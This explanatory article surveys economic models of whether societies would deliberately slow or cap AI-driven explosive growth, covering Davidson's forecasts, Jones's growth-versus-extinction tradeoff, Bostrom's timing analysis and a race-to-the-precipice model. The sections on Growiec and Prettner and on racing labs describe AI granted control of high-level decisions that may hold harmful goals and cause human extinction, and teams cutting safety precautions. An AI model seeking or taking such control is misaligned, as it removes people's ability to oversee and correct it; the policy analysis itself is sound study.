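# Would humanity deliberately slow AI-driven economic growth?

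## What explosive growth is and why people might decline it

Explosive growth is a hypothetical rise in world economic growth to about ten times its present rate. The usual measure is gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Since 1900 GWP has grown by about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a blog post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson used the term for growth of 30% a year, which would double GWP every two to three years. He found it plausible that artificial intelligence able to do human work could bring this about by 2100. He also mentioned, in one sentence, that people might become able to grow the economy that fast and choose not to.

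Growth compounds, so the gap between the rates is wider than it looks. Over ten years, 3% growth multiplies output by 1.3, 10% by 2.6, and 30% by 13.8. China grew at roughly 10% a year for four decades while it caught up with richer countries. Davidson illustrated the difference by imagining familiar changes happening ten times faster. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, and would have needed only seven years at that speed. Going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983, which cost about $10,000 and allowed half an hour of talk, to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years.

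Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tightened the definition slightly by requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. A quick rebound from a war or disaster therefore does not qualify.

### The feedback loop

Davidson's case starts from the fact that growth has sped up before. On the available estimates, annual growth in gross world product (GWP) first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. One explanation is a feedback loop in which new ideas, such as better farming methods, raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop ran faster each time. It broke around 1880 in the rich countries, where families began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Extra output then made people richer without increasing the population, and income per person in the leading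 economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year since.

AI systems that could replace human workers would restore this feedback loop. More output pays for more AI workers, who produce more ideas, which raise output further. The loop is powerful because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Doubling the number of factories and workers doubles output with existing ideas, and more than doubles it with better ones. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Davidson's models include this effect, and with realistic parameter values the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to offset it.

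The historical half of this argument is the shakier one. Estimates of output before 1500 are so poor that growth may have been flat for thousands of years and then jumped once, around the industrial revolution. The other half needs no ancient data. Suppose machines can do every job, so that output depends on machines alone:

Y = AK

Y is yearly output, K is the stock of capital (machines, including the computers and robots that do the work), and A is the amount that each unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, interpret A as how many machines a machine can build per year. People save and reinvest a share s of output, and a share δ of the machines wears out each year. The capital stock therefore changes by sAK − δK over the year. Dividing by K gives its growth rate, and with A constant output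 grows at the same rate:

growth = sA − δ

With made-up but not outlandish values of 25% for s, 5% for δ and 1.4 for A, growth is 30%. If better technology doubles A, growth rises to 65%. If technology reaches a ceiling, growth stops accelerating but continues at a rate of sA − δ. The whole difference from today is that human labour does not appear in the formula. Today, a firm that keeps buying laptops soon runs out of people to use them.

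Erdil and Besiroglu also considered a more cautious case, in which technology stands still and only the numbers of machines and AI workers grow. They assumed that labour accounts for 70% of production. Growth then passes 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. From a rough estimate of the computing done by a human brain, they put that cost at about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough. Western countries have saved at such rates, and East Asian ones have saved much more. The result depends on the large assumption that software will use computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

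Saving is the part of the formula that people already choose. In the example above, a fall in s from 25% to 10% would cut growth from 30% to 9%. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about savers, growth would not slow this way without a policy, even as very rich people lose interest in getting richer. While technology improves, the return on saving rises so steeply that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. The exception is if people's desire to consume more fades faster and faster, without limit, as their income rises. Slower growth would therefore probably require a collective decision.

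### Why anyone would turn it down

Davidson's blog post closes with seven reasons to doubt that explosive growth will happen. The first is an unanticipated bottleneck, such as mining and moving raw materials being hard to speed up, or scientific experiments taking time. He rates this among the strongest objections. The second is that perhaps "we will choose to grow slowly and sustainably", even if we are able to grow much faster. The other five are that ideas get harder to find, AI may never take over some essential tasks, technology may have limits, growth may depend on accumulating capital more than on ideas, and we don't know what drives growth. Only the second reason describes a case where people could have explosive growth but decline it. Davidson does not develop it there, though he warns earlier in the post that explosive growth "would not necessarily be a good outcome", since that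 depends on how it affects human welfare and the planet.

Others have since defended his word "sustainably". In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) draw on post-growth economics, a school that rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. They argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because economic activity has always used a lot of energy and materials. They doubt that greater efficiency would prevent this, because when a factory becomes more efficient, its owners tend to produce more instead of using fewer resources. They add that more income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs, and they recommend "collective self-limitation", in which communities decide together how much is enough.

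The environmental case against explosive growth depends partly on how much growth increases resource use. GWP measures value, so a better phone raises it without using more metal. Trammell and Korinek also note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to Earth, and that natural resources earn under 5% of income. These facts show that fast growth could continue for some time, but not that it would spare the climate or wildlife. At 30% growth, resource use per unit of output would have to fall by 23% a year, or 93% in a decade, just to keep total use constant, compared with about 3% a year at 3% growth. Nobody has shown whether an economy run by AI could manage the steeper decline.

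Safety is a separate reason to decline explosive growth, because faster growth means faster deployment of AI systems that people may not yet know how to control. Economists have begun to model this tradeoff. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites Jones's work on trading AI-driven growth against the risk of human extinction, and a finding by Acemoglu and Lensman that gradual adoption may be best when a technology's harms are uncertain and its adopters do not bear all of them.

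### Where choice fits in Davidson's estimate

In Appendix G of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), the full study behind the blog post, Davidson builds up his probability step by step. He gives an 80% probability that "AI robots", each able to replace one human worker at lower cost, would drive explosive growth "absent any unintended bottlenecks". He starts with the 80% weight he gives to theories in which ideas are the source of growth, raises it to 90% because several rival theories also predict explosive growth, and lowers it back to 80% in case none of the theories holds in such a strange economy.

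He then gave a 25% chance that an unanticipated bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, which leaves 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. He admitted he had done very little research on bottlenecks, and wrote that he would have said something like 75% if he had picked the final number directly.

This calculation has no separate probability for a deliberate choice to prevent explosive growth. Such a choice does not fit well in the 25% for unintended bottlenecks, although Davidson did include regulation of the use of AI when he listed possible bottlenecks in the main text. The 60% is best read as the chance that human-replacing AI leads to explosive growth if nobody decides to prevent it. On that reading, a 10% chance of a successful refusal would lower it to 54%, and a 50% chance would lower it to 30%.

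To estimate the chance of explosive growth this century, Davidson also needed the chance that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time, which he put at about 45%. Multiplying that by 60% gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth from other causes brings the total to roughly 30%. (The blog post has 25%.) He called these numbers unstable and thought that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

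They are also estimates from 2021, and the 45% is probably the most out of date. O'Neill and colleagues note that in 2020 the median forecast on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system around 2062; by April 2026 the median was 2032. Davidson's later work also points towards faster growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere produced runaway growth within six years. These changes may not show up in national accounts soon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

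### Bottlenecks, delays and caps

A bottleneck slows growth without anyone choosing slower growth. In Davidson's example, if machines make bread and cheese but a person still has to assemble the sandwiches, the person's speed limits how many get made. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes recent models by Jones and Tonetti in which "weak links" that improve slowly hold back the whole economy while everything else improves quickly. Even so, a bottleneck may not limit growth until it is already fast. Davidson thought it 80% likely that a bottleneck strong enough to rule out 30% growth would still permit more than 5%.

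A deliberate slowdown is a choice to grow, or to develop AI, more slowly than is feasible, for the sake of safety, control or sustainability. Some limits fall between a bottleneck and a choice. For example, a licensing rule written decades ago to protect patients is a bottleneck if it keeps AI out of medicine, but it becomes a choice if a parliament keeps it to slow economic change. A decision to slow down constrains only those who make it and those they can compel, while a shortage of copper constrains every country that needs copper.

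A deliberate slowdown can be a delay, which postpones fast growth without changing its eventual rate, or a cap, which holds growth below the feasible rate for as long as the cap lasts. The table compares the two, starting when 30% growth becomes possible. Its larger figures are arithmetic, not forecasts, because some physical limit would surely intervene.

| Path | Output after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
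|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown: 30% throughout | 13.8 times | 190 times | 2,620 times |
| Delay: 3% for ten years, then 30% | 1.3 times | 18.5 times | 255 times |
| Cap: 10% throughout | 2.6 times | 6.7 times | 17.4 times |
| No explosive growth: 3% throughout | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |

The delay is stricter than the cap for its first ten years, but the delayed economy overtakes the capped one about four years after the delay ends. A delay could therefore satisfy someone who mainly wants time to make AI safe, while someone who objects to the economy becoming vastly larger needs a cap.

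This is also why a ten-year delay need not change the answer to Davidson's question of whether explosive growth will begin by 2100. He took 2080 as the latest date at which human-replacing AI could arrive and still leave time for growth to reach 30%. He considered that date conservative because he expected the acceleration to take years, not decades. If such AI were feasible in 2032, the Metaculus date, a ten-year delay would move it to 2042, still 38 years before Davidson's cutoff. A ten-year delay would change the answer only if the technology would otherwise arrive in the 2070s.

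A 10% cap on annual growth rules out explosive growth for as long as it holds. A short burst of faster growth would not count as explosive either, on Davidson's strict wording. Appendix G counts only periods of more than ten years in which growth per person stays above 30% a year. If the world grew at 30% for five years, became 3.7 times as rich, and people then decided that this was enough, it would not qualify.

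### What a slowdown would have to slow

People who want slower growth could limit AI research, the use of AI, or output itself. Slower research holds back A in the formula and may postpone the day when machines can do every job. Limits on use keep humans in some jobs that machines could do, so the formula never fully applies. Limits on output act on K, for instance by rationing the energy or computing power that machines run on.

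Limits on use are the most familiar of these, and they may be the weakest. According to the quotation that opens the slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), rules and social choices could easily slow the spread of AI in medicine or law, but AI able to automate AI research would be enough by itself, since the automated researchers could then solve whatever stood in the way of automating everything else. However, research costs money, and an economy that refuses to use AI earns less to spend on it. This objection has some force, because higher output paying for research is one of the two loops in the 2026 model. But in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, 5% automation outside software was enough for explosive growth. If that is anywhere near right, limits on use would have to be extremely tight to prevent it.

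Limits on research can also leave gaps. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three sources could sustain accelerating AI progress alone: about 50% for better AI software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates concern AI progress, not GWP, but they suggest that AI progress could keep accelerating through the chip industry if a ban covered only software research.

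O'Neill and colleagues offer the clearest example of limiting output, or at least its physical inputs. They propose caps on data centres' energy use, "compute budgets", and high taxes on AI applications that consume a lot of resources. These limits would constrain AI however capable the software became. They would not quite cap GWP, which could still rise as people found better uses for the same energy.

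Any slowdown that prevents explosive growth has to meet three conditions. Enough people must want it, including those with the power to impose it. It must cover every country able to grow fast, because GWP adds up the output of all countries. Davidson, discussing bottlenecks in general, thought that one country willing to remove them would be enough for explosive growth. The slowdown must also last, for a few years if the aim is to finish some safety work, or indefinitely if the aim is a smaller economy. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly concluded that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but generally only with lasting global coordination and perhaps control over many scattered actors. They doubted this was feasible, given how much each actor stands to gain and how quickly the cost of training AI falls.

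As that cost falls, more companies and countries can afford the AI that fast growth requires each year, so an agreement that includes every capable party at the start may miss several of them twenty years later. Slowing research would ease this problem, because better algorithms and chips lower the cost. Limiting use would help much less. Members would also be more tempted to leave over time, because the lost output grows. After ten years under a 10% cap, the world would have about a fifth of the output it could have had, and after twenty years about one twenty-eighth.

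## Economic models of when slower growth is worth choosing

Ordinary economics offers two reasons why a well-informed society might rationally turn down a much higher income. The first is diminishing marginal utility, where each extra dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. The second is that people have to be alive to enjoy what they buy. As they grow richer, they value another year of life more and another percentage point of consumption (the goods and services they use) less.

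Charles Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, put these two facts into a model in which some technologies save lives, as vaccines do, and others endanger them, for example through nuclear accidents. In the thought experiment behind the model, quoted by the blog The Incidental Economist, nearly every new idea is beneficial, but there is a tiny chance that the next one will kill a huge number of people. Society must choose whether to keep playing this "Russian roulette" forever or decide at some point that it consumes enough. Jones found that the answer depends on people's preferences. Under the preferences economists usually assume, the value of life can rise faster than consumption, and society does better to shift research from new products towards saving lives. The best growth rate for consumption may then be well below the feasible one, and in some cases it is zero. People in this model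 cap growth because they are rich enough to care more about surviving, not because they hit a bottleneck.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied the same reasoning to AI. Suppose an AI system raises consumption at a rate g, and each year it runs carries a probability r of killing everyone. After T years:

consumption = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−rT)

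Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and holding consumption constant afterwards, so the only decision is how large T should be. Another year of AI brings a gain of g in consumption and a probability r of losing everything. It is worth running as long as

r × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the cost is 6% against a gain of 10%, and society should switch the AI on. With a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and it should never start. For 30% growth the break-even risk is 5% a year.

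Since v rises as people get richer, a society that starts will eventually want to stop. When it stops depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number γ (gamma):

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū − c^(1−γ)/(γ−1), if γ is above 1

Here u is wellbeing per year, and Jones sets the constant ū so that v is 6 today. With γ = 1, called logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. With a higher γ, wellbeing has a ceiling. For example, if c is consumption relative to today's American average, γ = 2 gives u = 7 − 1/c. The average American then has 6 units of wellbeing today, and even infinite consumption would add only one more.

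The results depend mostly on this difference. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best choice under logarithmic utility is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the best choice is 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction. With γ = 3, it is 2.4 years.

Raising growth to 30% in the same formula barely changes how long the AI should run. With γ = 2, it should run for about five years, during which consumption grows 4.4-fold. So a planner with these preferences would choose a period of very fast growth too short to count as explosive on Davidson's strict definition, and then stop the AI.

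Economists mostly favour values of γ above 1. Jones finds values at or below 1 unappealing because they imply that a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. But nobody has observed how people value consumption fifty times today's level, so the value of γ at the incomes that matter here is a guess.

People would also disagree about how much risk to accept, depending on how much they consume. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, someone with half the average American consumption has a v of 2.5 and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average should accept at most 0.8%. Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing to gamble than rich ones, which suggests that support for a slowdown would be strongest where people already live well.

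### Longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, society takes a single extinction risk when it adopts the AI, instead of a risk every year. If humanity survives, consumption either grows at 10% a year instead of 2% or becomes infinite immediately. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

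| Preferences | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2 and no medical gains, 30% growth would justify an extinction risk of 6.3%, hardly more than 10% growth would. A society with γ = 2 that could grow at 30% would cap growth at 10% if doing so removed an extinction risk of 1.5%. With logarithmic utility, it would accept the cap only if the risk removed exceeded about 48%.

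Medical progress matters much more than growth when γ is 2 or 3, because the wellbeing people get from consumption approaches a ceiling while extra years of life keep adding to it. Longer lives also offset extinction risk directly, since both affect survival. This result depends on the assumption that AI would double lifespans and that slower progress would not.

Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on whether AI also brings medical gains. When Jones lowers the discount rate (how much less a planner values benefits that come later), the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without medical gains, but rises from 30% to 91% with them. The 91% should not be taken too seriously, because births continue at the same rate in this model while deaths fall, so part of the benefit comes from a faster-growing population.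 In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%.

The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower all these thresholds. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, an online extension of Jones's paper, adds the option to pause, and a 2025 correction to its code showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

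### When the best choice is not to build it

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a harsher conclusion. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that very fast growth requires people to hand over high-level decisions to such an AI, because human managers and officials would otherwise slow growth. In their model, humanity can either keep control, with the economy growing at 1.75% a year, or give up control, with growth between 5% and 40% a year.

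Handing control to an AI can lead to extinction in two ways. The AI may have harmful goals from the start, with probability q, or it may start with good goals but fail to correct them when circumstances change, with probability k. The total risk after a handover is q + (1 − q)k. If q and k were both 10%, the total would be 19%.

The paper then calculates the highest risk of immediate extinction that a planner acting for everyone would accept. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 1% a year, that risk is 69% under logarithmic utility and about seven in a million with γ = 2. It also calculates how long humanity would have to survive for the handover to be worthwhile if extinction were certain to follow eventually: 85 years under logarithmic utility and 1,186 years with γ = 2.

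The figures for γ = 2 depend on an extreme assumption about the value of life. In this model, wellbeing is zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and the published figures match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. People that far above subsistence gain almost nothing from further growth. A year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. Using Jones's value in the same equations raises the acceptable risk from seven in a million to 4.8% and shortens the 1,186 years to about 300.

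Even so, many estimates of the danger are above 4.8%. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the risk of extinction at about 10% to 25%, and that forecasters on Metaculus put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 8%. A planner with γ = 2 who believed any of these estimates would decline the technology if its only benefit were higher consumption. But the case for refusing depends heavily on what AI would do for medicine, and the model leaves out longer lives. If AI also doubled lifespans, Jones's threshold of 29% would apply, and the same planner would go ahead.

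### Going slowly in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) gives a reason for slower growth that does not rely on diminishing marginal utility. Its model has a planner who maximizes average output minus damages. Each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors using it cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots after finding that they harm learning. Damages grow with the technology's power.

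Waiting has value here because the planner learns more about whether a disaster is coming. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that one is coming, and if so it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming drops to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The planner starts with the sectors where harm would be smallest and adds the others as confidence grows, slowly at first and then faster.

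In the paper's example, the old technology grows at 2% a year, half the sectors using the new one could not switch back, and damages would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows at 3.8%, almost 60.

Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly when a disaster would do large damage. This is because faster growth makes the technology more powerful and so makes a disaster worse, and because a short wait gives up only a small part of the benefits when the long-run benefits are enormous. But if a disaster would do less damage in a sector than the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

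These waiting times do not apply to explosive growth. The new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, and at 2.6% growth it is only about 13% better after 20 years, so waiting loses little. At 30% growth, the losses from waiting would become large almost immediately. The equations would also no longer apply, because they give future output infinite value unless the discount rate (4% in the example) is higher than the growth rate.

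The argument for waiting also depends on society learning about harms at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Some harms only become visible in use, so a slower rollout also delays learning about them. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors first might then be worthwhile.

Other economists prefer to let companies adopt AI and make them pay for any damage. Gans, of the University of Toronto, concludes that in many situations such liability works better than restrictions imposed beforehand. Liability may also discourage innovation. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability law. Liability is useless against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

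Without any policy, companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, can profit from spreading disinformation that does great harm to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector would correct this. If a government lacks the information to set those taxes, it could still improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. Both policies limit the use of AI, not research into it.

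### What would the extra growth be for?

Some people might want growth to slow even if AI were perfectly safe. In *Comments from reviewer*, an economist who read a draft of Davidson's study asked how long it would take everyone to become as rich as a person could need to be. The reviewer took $4 billion, about how much Bill Gates's fortune grew in a year, as a rough upper limit on what one person could consume annually. Starting from about $23,000, average income would reach that limit in about 46 years at 30% growth, compared with 600 to 800 years at 2%. Further research might have little point after that.

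Davidson replied that people might still want better technology to consume more from the same resources, and that this could sustain 30% growth for longer. The reviewer agreed, but suggested that people might come to want something like variety instead. Innovation and happiness could then keep rising while GWP per person levelled off.

This satiation argument better explains why explosive growth might end than why it might never begin. People who wanted no more than $1 million a year each would still need 14 years of 30% growth to reach it, which is long enough to meet Davidson's definition. Average income could also reach that level with most of the money going to a few owners of AI companies. Everyone else would then have good reason to want more growth, or at least redistribution.

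A different objection is that explosive growth would destroy things that money cannot replace. Many people want to be useful, to earn their place in a community and to rely on friends who also rely on them. If machines did everything better and almost for free, people would need each other less. Many also value wilderness and authenticity, and would not trade a real forest or friend for a convincing imitation. They also tend to prefer gradual change to shocks. On this view, people who thought carefully about what they wanted would choose a slower and less convenient world.

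People could welcome each raise and still regret the overall result of explosive growth, because explosive growth also changes the society around them. Hardly anyone turns down a raise, and someone earning $100,000 would probably accept $300,000 two years from now. But people do sometimes stay in a declining town near their family when they could earn more elsewhere. One person who accepts higher pay can still have neighbours who need their help, but not if machines meet everybody's needs. This is a reason to decide collectively, though it doesn't show how much income people would give up.

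### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who is also likely to die without it. The operation stands for developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which he thinks could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because about 170,000 people die every day, and faster progress might save many of them.

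His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

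Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait while safety improves, since launching now and never launching are not the only options. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a table of the best delays. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months when the risk starts at 20% and over nine years when it starts at 50%. A later version adds a 3% discount rate, some aversion to risk and a life after superintelligence that is twice as good, which changes the delays to 1.1 and 8.4 years. If the risk starts at 5% or less and falls by no more than a tenth each year, the best delay is zero.

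The shortest of these delays depend on a death rate that is too high. If people live another 40 years on average and the death rate is constant, 2.5% of them die each year, or about 200 million in the first year. The actual number is 62 million a year (170,000 a day), or about 0.8%, because most people are far from old age. Using 0.8% in Bostrom's basic model lengthens the delay from eight months to about a decade, though the result is still a delay rather than a cap.

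The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so a pause just before deployment would achieve more than one today. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by coming too early and discrediting later ones, or by becoming an unintended permanent ban.

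Waiting would do much less harm if medicine could advance without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now. Specialised medical AI might make that possible, and a society could use it while holding back other AI. It is unclear whether AI that limited could advance medicine so much.

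Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today. This matters a great deal because he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if future generations also count and the delay makes extinction less likely. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that counting only existing people may not be the correct view, but could be part of a better one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

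Delay does more harm where people are poor. A country with an average income of $2,000 would need 83 years at 3% growth to reach $23,000, but only nine years at 30%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since poor and sick people have less to lose and less time to wait. This assumes that they would share in the gains. He also describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity can already destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth could then make long-run survival more likely by shortening the dangerous period.

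### One planner and many decision-makers

Most of these calculations are about what a single planner should do on everyone's behalf. Jones explicitly sets aside how anyone could shut AI down. In practice, companies and governments make the decisions, and their own interests tend to favour speed. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones.

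Growiec and Prettner add that the choice may fall to a few heads of AI labs, whose careers suggest that they are less averse to risk than most people. Competition may also push them to take risks they would rather avoid. The planner in Jones's first model can run the AI for five years and then switch it off everywhere, but a government can switch off only the systems it controls, and its citizens remain in danger if a rival keeps a similar system running.

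## Whether one country that refuses can undo a slowdown

Davidson thinks that if most of the world agreed to grow slowly, one country that refused would be enough for explosive growth. He expects "huge incentives to remove bottlenecks to growth". He argues similarly that if most people insisted on human carers, priests and athletes, a single group that was happy with machines could grow explosively and in time dominate world output. He also doubts that every country would stop spending on things that bring relative power, such as military technology.

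In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Davidson said he really hoped people would make a specific effort to slow AI down. Unless that effort included everybody, he expected AI capabilities to improve about 1,000-fold in a year once AI could do the work of the leading labs' researchers.

The arithmetic of the holdout is simple. If it grows at 30% a year and everyone else at 3%, it gains on them by about 26% a year, since 1.30/1.03 is 1.26. Starting from a share h of world output, it matches the combined output of all the others after

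years = ln((1 − h)/h) / ln(1.30/1.03)

| Holdout's starting share of world output | If the rest grow at 3% | If the rest grow at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 years | 28 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 13 years |
| 25% (about the share of the United States) | 5 years | 7 years |

The effect on GWP comes late. After ten years, a holdout that began with 1% of world output would have about 9%, and GWP would be growing at between 5% and 6%. GWP growth would pass 30% only if the holdout itself grew faster than 30%. A holdout that began with a 1% share and grew at 40% a year would take 18 years to bring GWP growth to that level.

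Other countries would therefore have a decade or more to react to a small holdout. They might use the time to cut it off. But they might also abandon the slowdown themselves, because a country whose share of the world economy rises ninefold in ten years would alarm its neighbours long before it overtook them.

### What a holdout needs from everyone else

The calculation assumes that a country can grow this fast alone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson examined that assumption, leaving aside military intervention by other countries. He found that a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with each other and used the same AI. It would first need more than half of world output. That threshold does not protect a slowdown, because the other countries have chosen not to use their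 larger combined economy to grow faster.

Davidson's point about supply chains matters more here. No country can make advanced chips alone without a huge loss of productivity, because the essential steps take place in many countries. He imagines a sudden end to trade briefly cutting output to a third.

The damage to a holdout could be greater. In the formula growth = sA − δ, with the values that gave 30% growth earlier, an embargo that cut A (output per unit of capital) to a third would reduce growth to under 7%. At that rate, a country with 1% of world output would need about 130 years, instead of 20, to match the rest of the world. It would try to rebuild the missing industries with help from AI researchers. Davidson thinks the setback could be brief for an economy that is already doubling every year or faster, but a holdout that lost its imports early would have to reach that speed without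 them.

Energy is another limit on the holdout's growth. Even if the holdout used 10% less energy per unit of output each year, after 20 years of 30% growth it would need 23 times as much energy as it started with. If it uses 1% of the world's energy today, it would then need almost a quarter of what the whole world uses now.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that even a small nation could do so with a large enough head start in AI, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. A small holdout's success would therefore depend a lot on what other countries tolerate. Traders evade embargoes, and they would be tempted to sell to the fastest-growing economy in the world. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022. According to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025), American authorities have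 hidden location trackers in some chip shipments that they suspected might go to China illegally. Smuggling was evidently enough of a problem to justify the trackers, which are also one way governments can fight it.

An embargo would be much less effective against the United States or China. Both are large countries with nuclear weapons and many of the companies and factories that an AI industry needs. The argument that one holdout can undo a slowdown is therefore strongest for these two countries.

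### How a race erodes caution

Countries or companies that would all prefer to go slowly may still speed up because they fear each other. An early model of this comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

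score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly has a better chance of winning, but also a higher chance of disaster if it wins. The two effects balance when

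s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance is 80%. Extra rivals make each team less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do. The table gives the chance of disaster for several cases, worked out from the paper's formulas.

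| Teams | Range of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no skill levels | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Every row is safest when the teams know nobody's skill, including their own. When all the teams know each other's skill, the most skilled team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a team that is only just ahead takes hardly any precautions. But in the last row, where the teams are less hostile, it is safer for all the teams to know each other's skill than for each to know only its own. Adding teams can lower the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then likely to be good enough not to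 cut corners.

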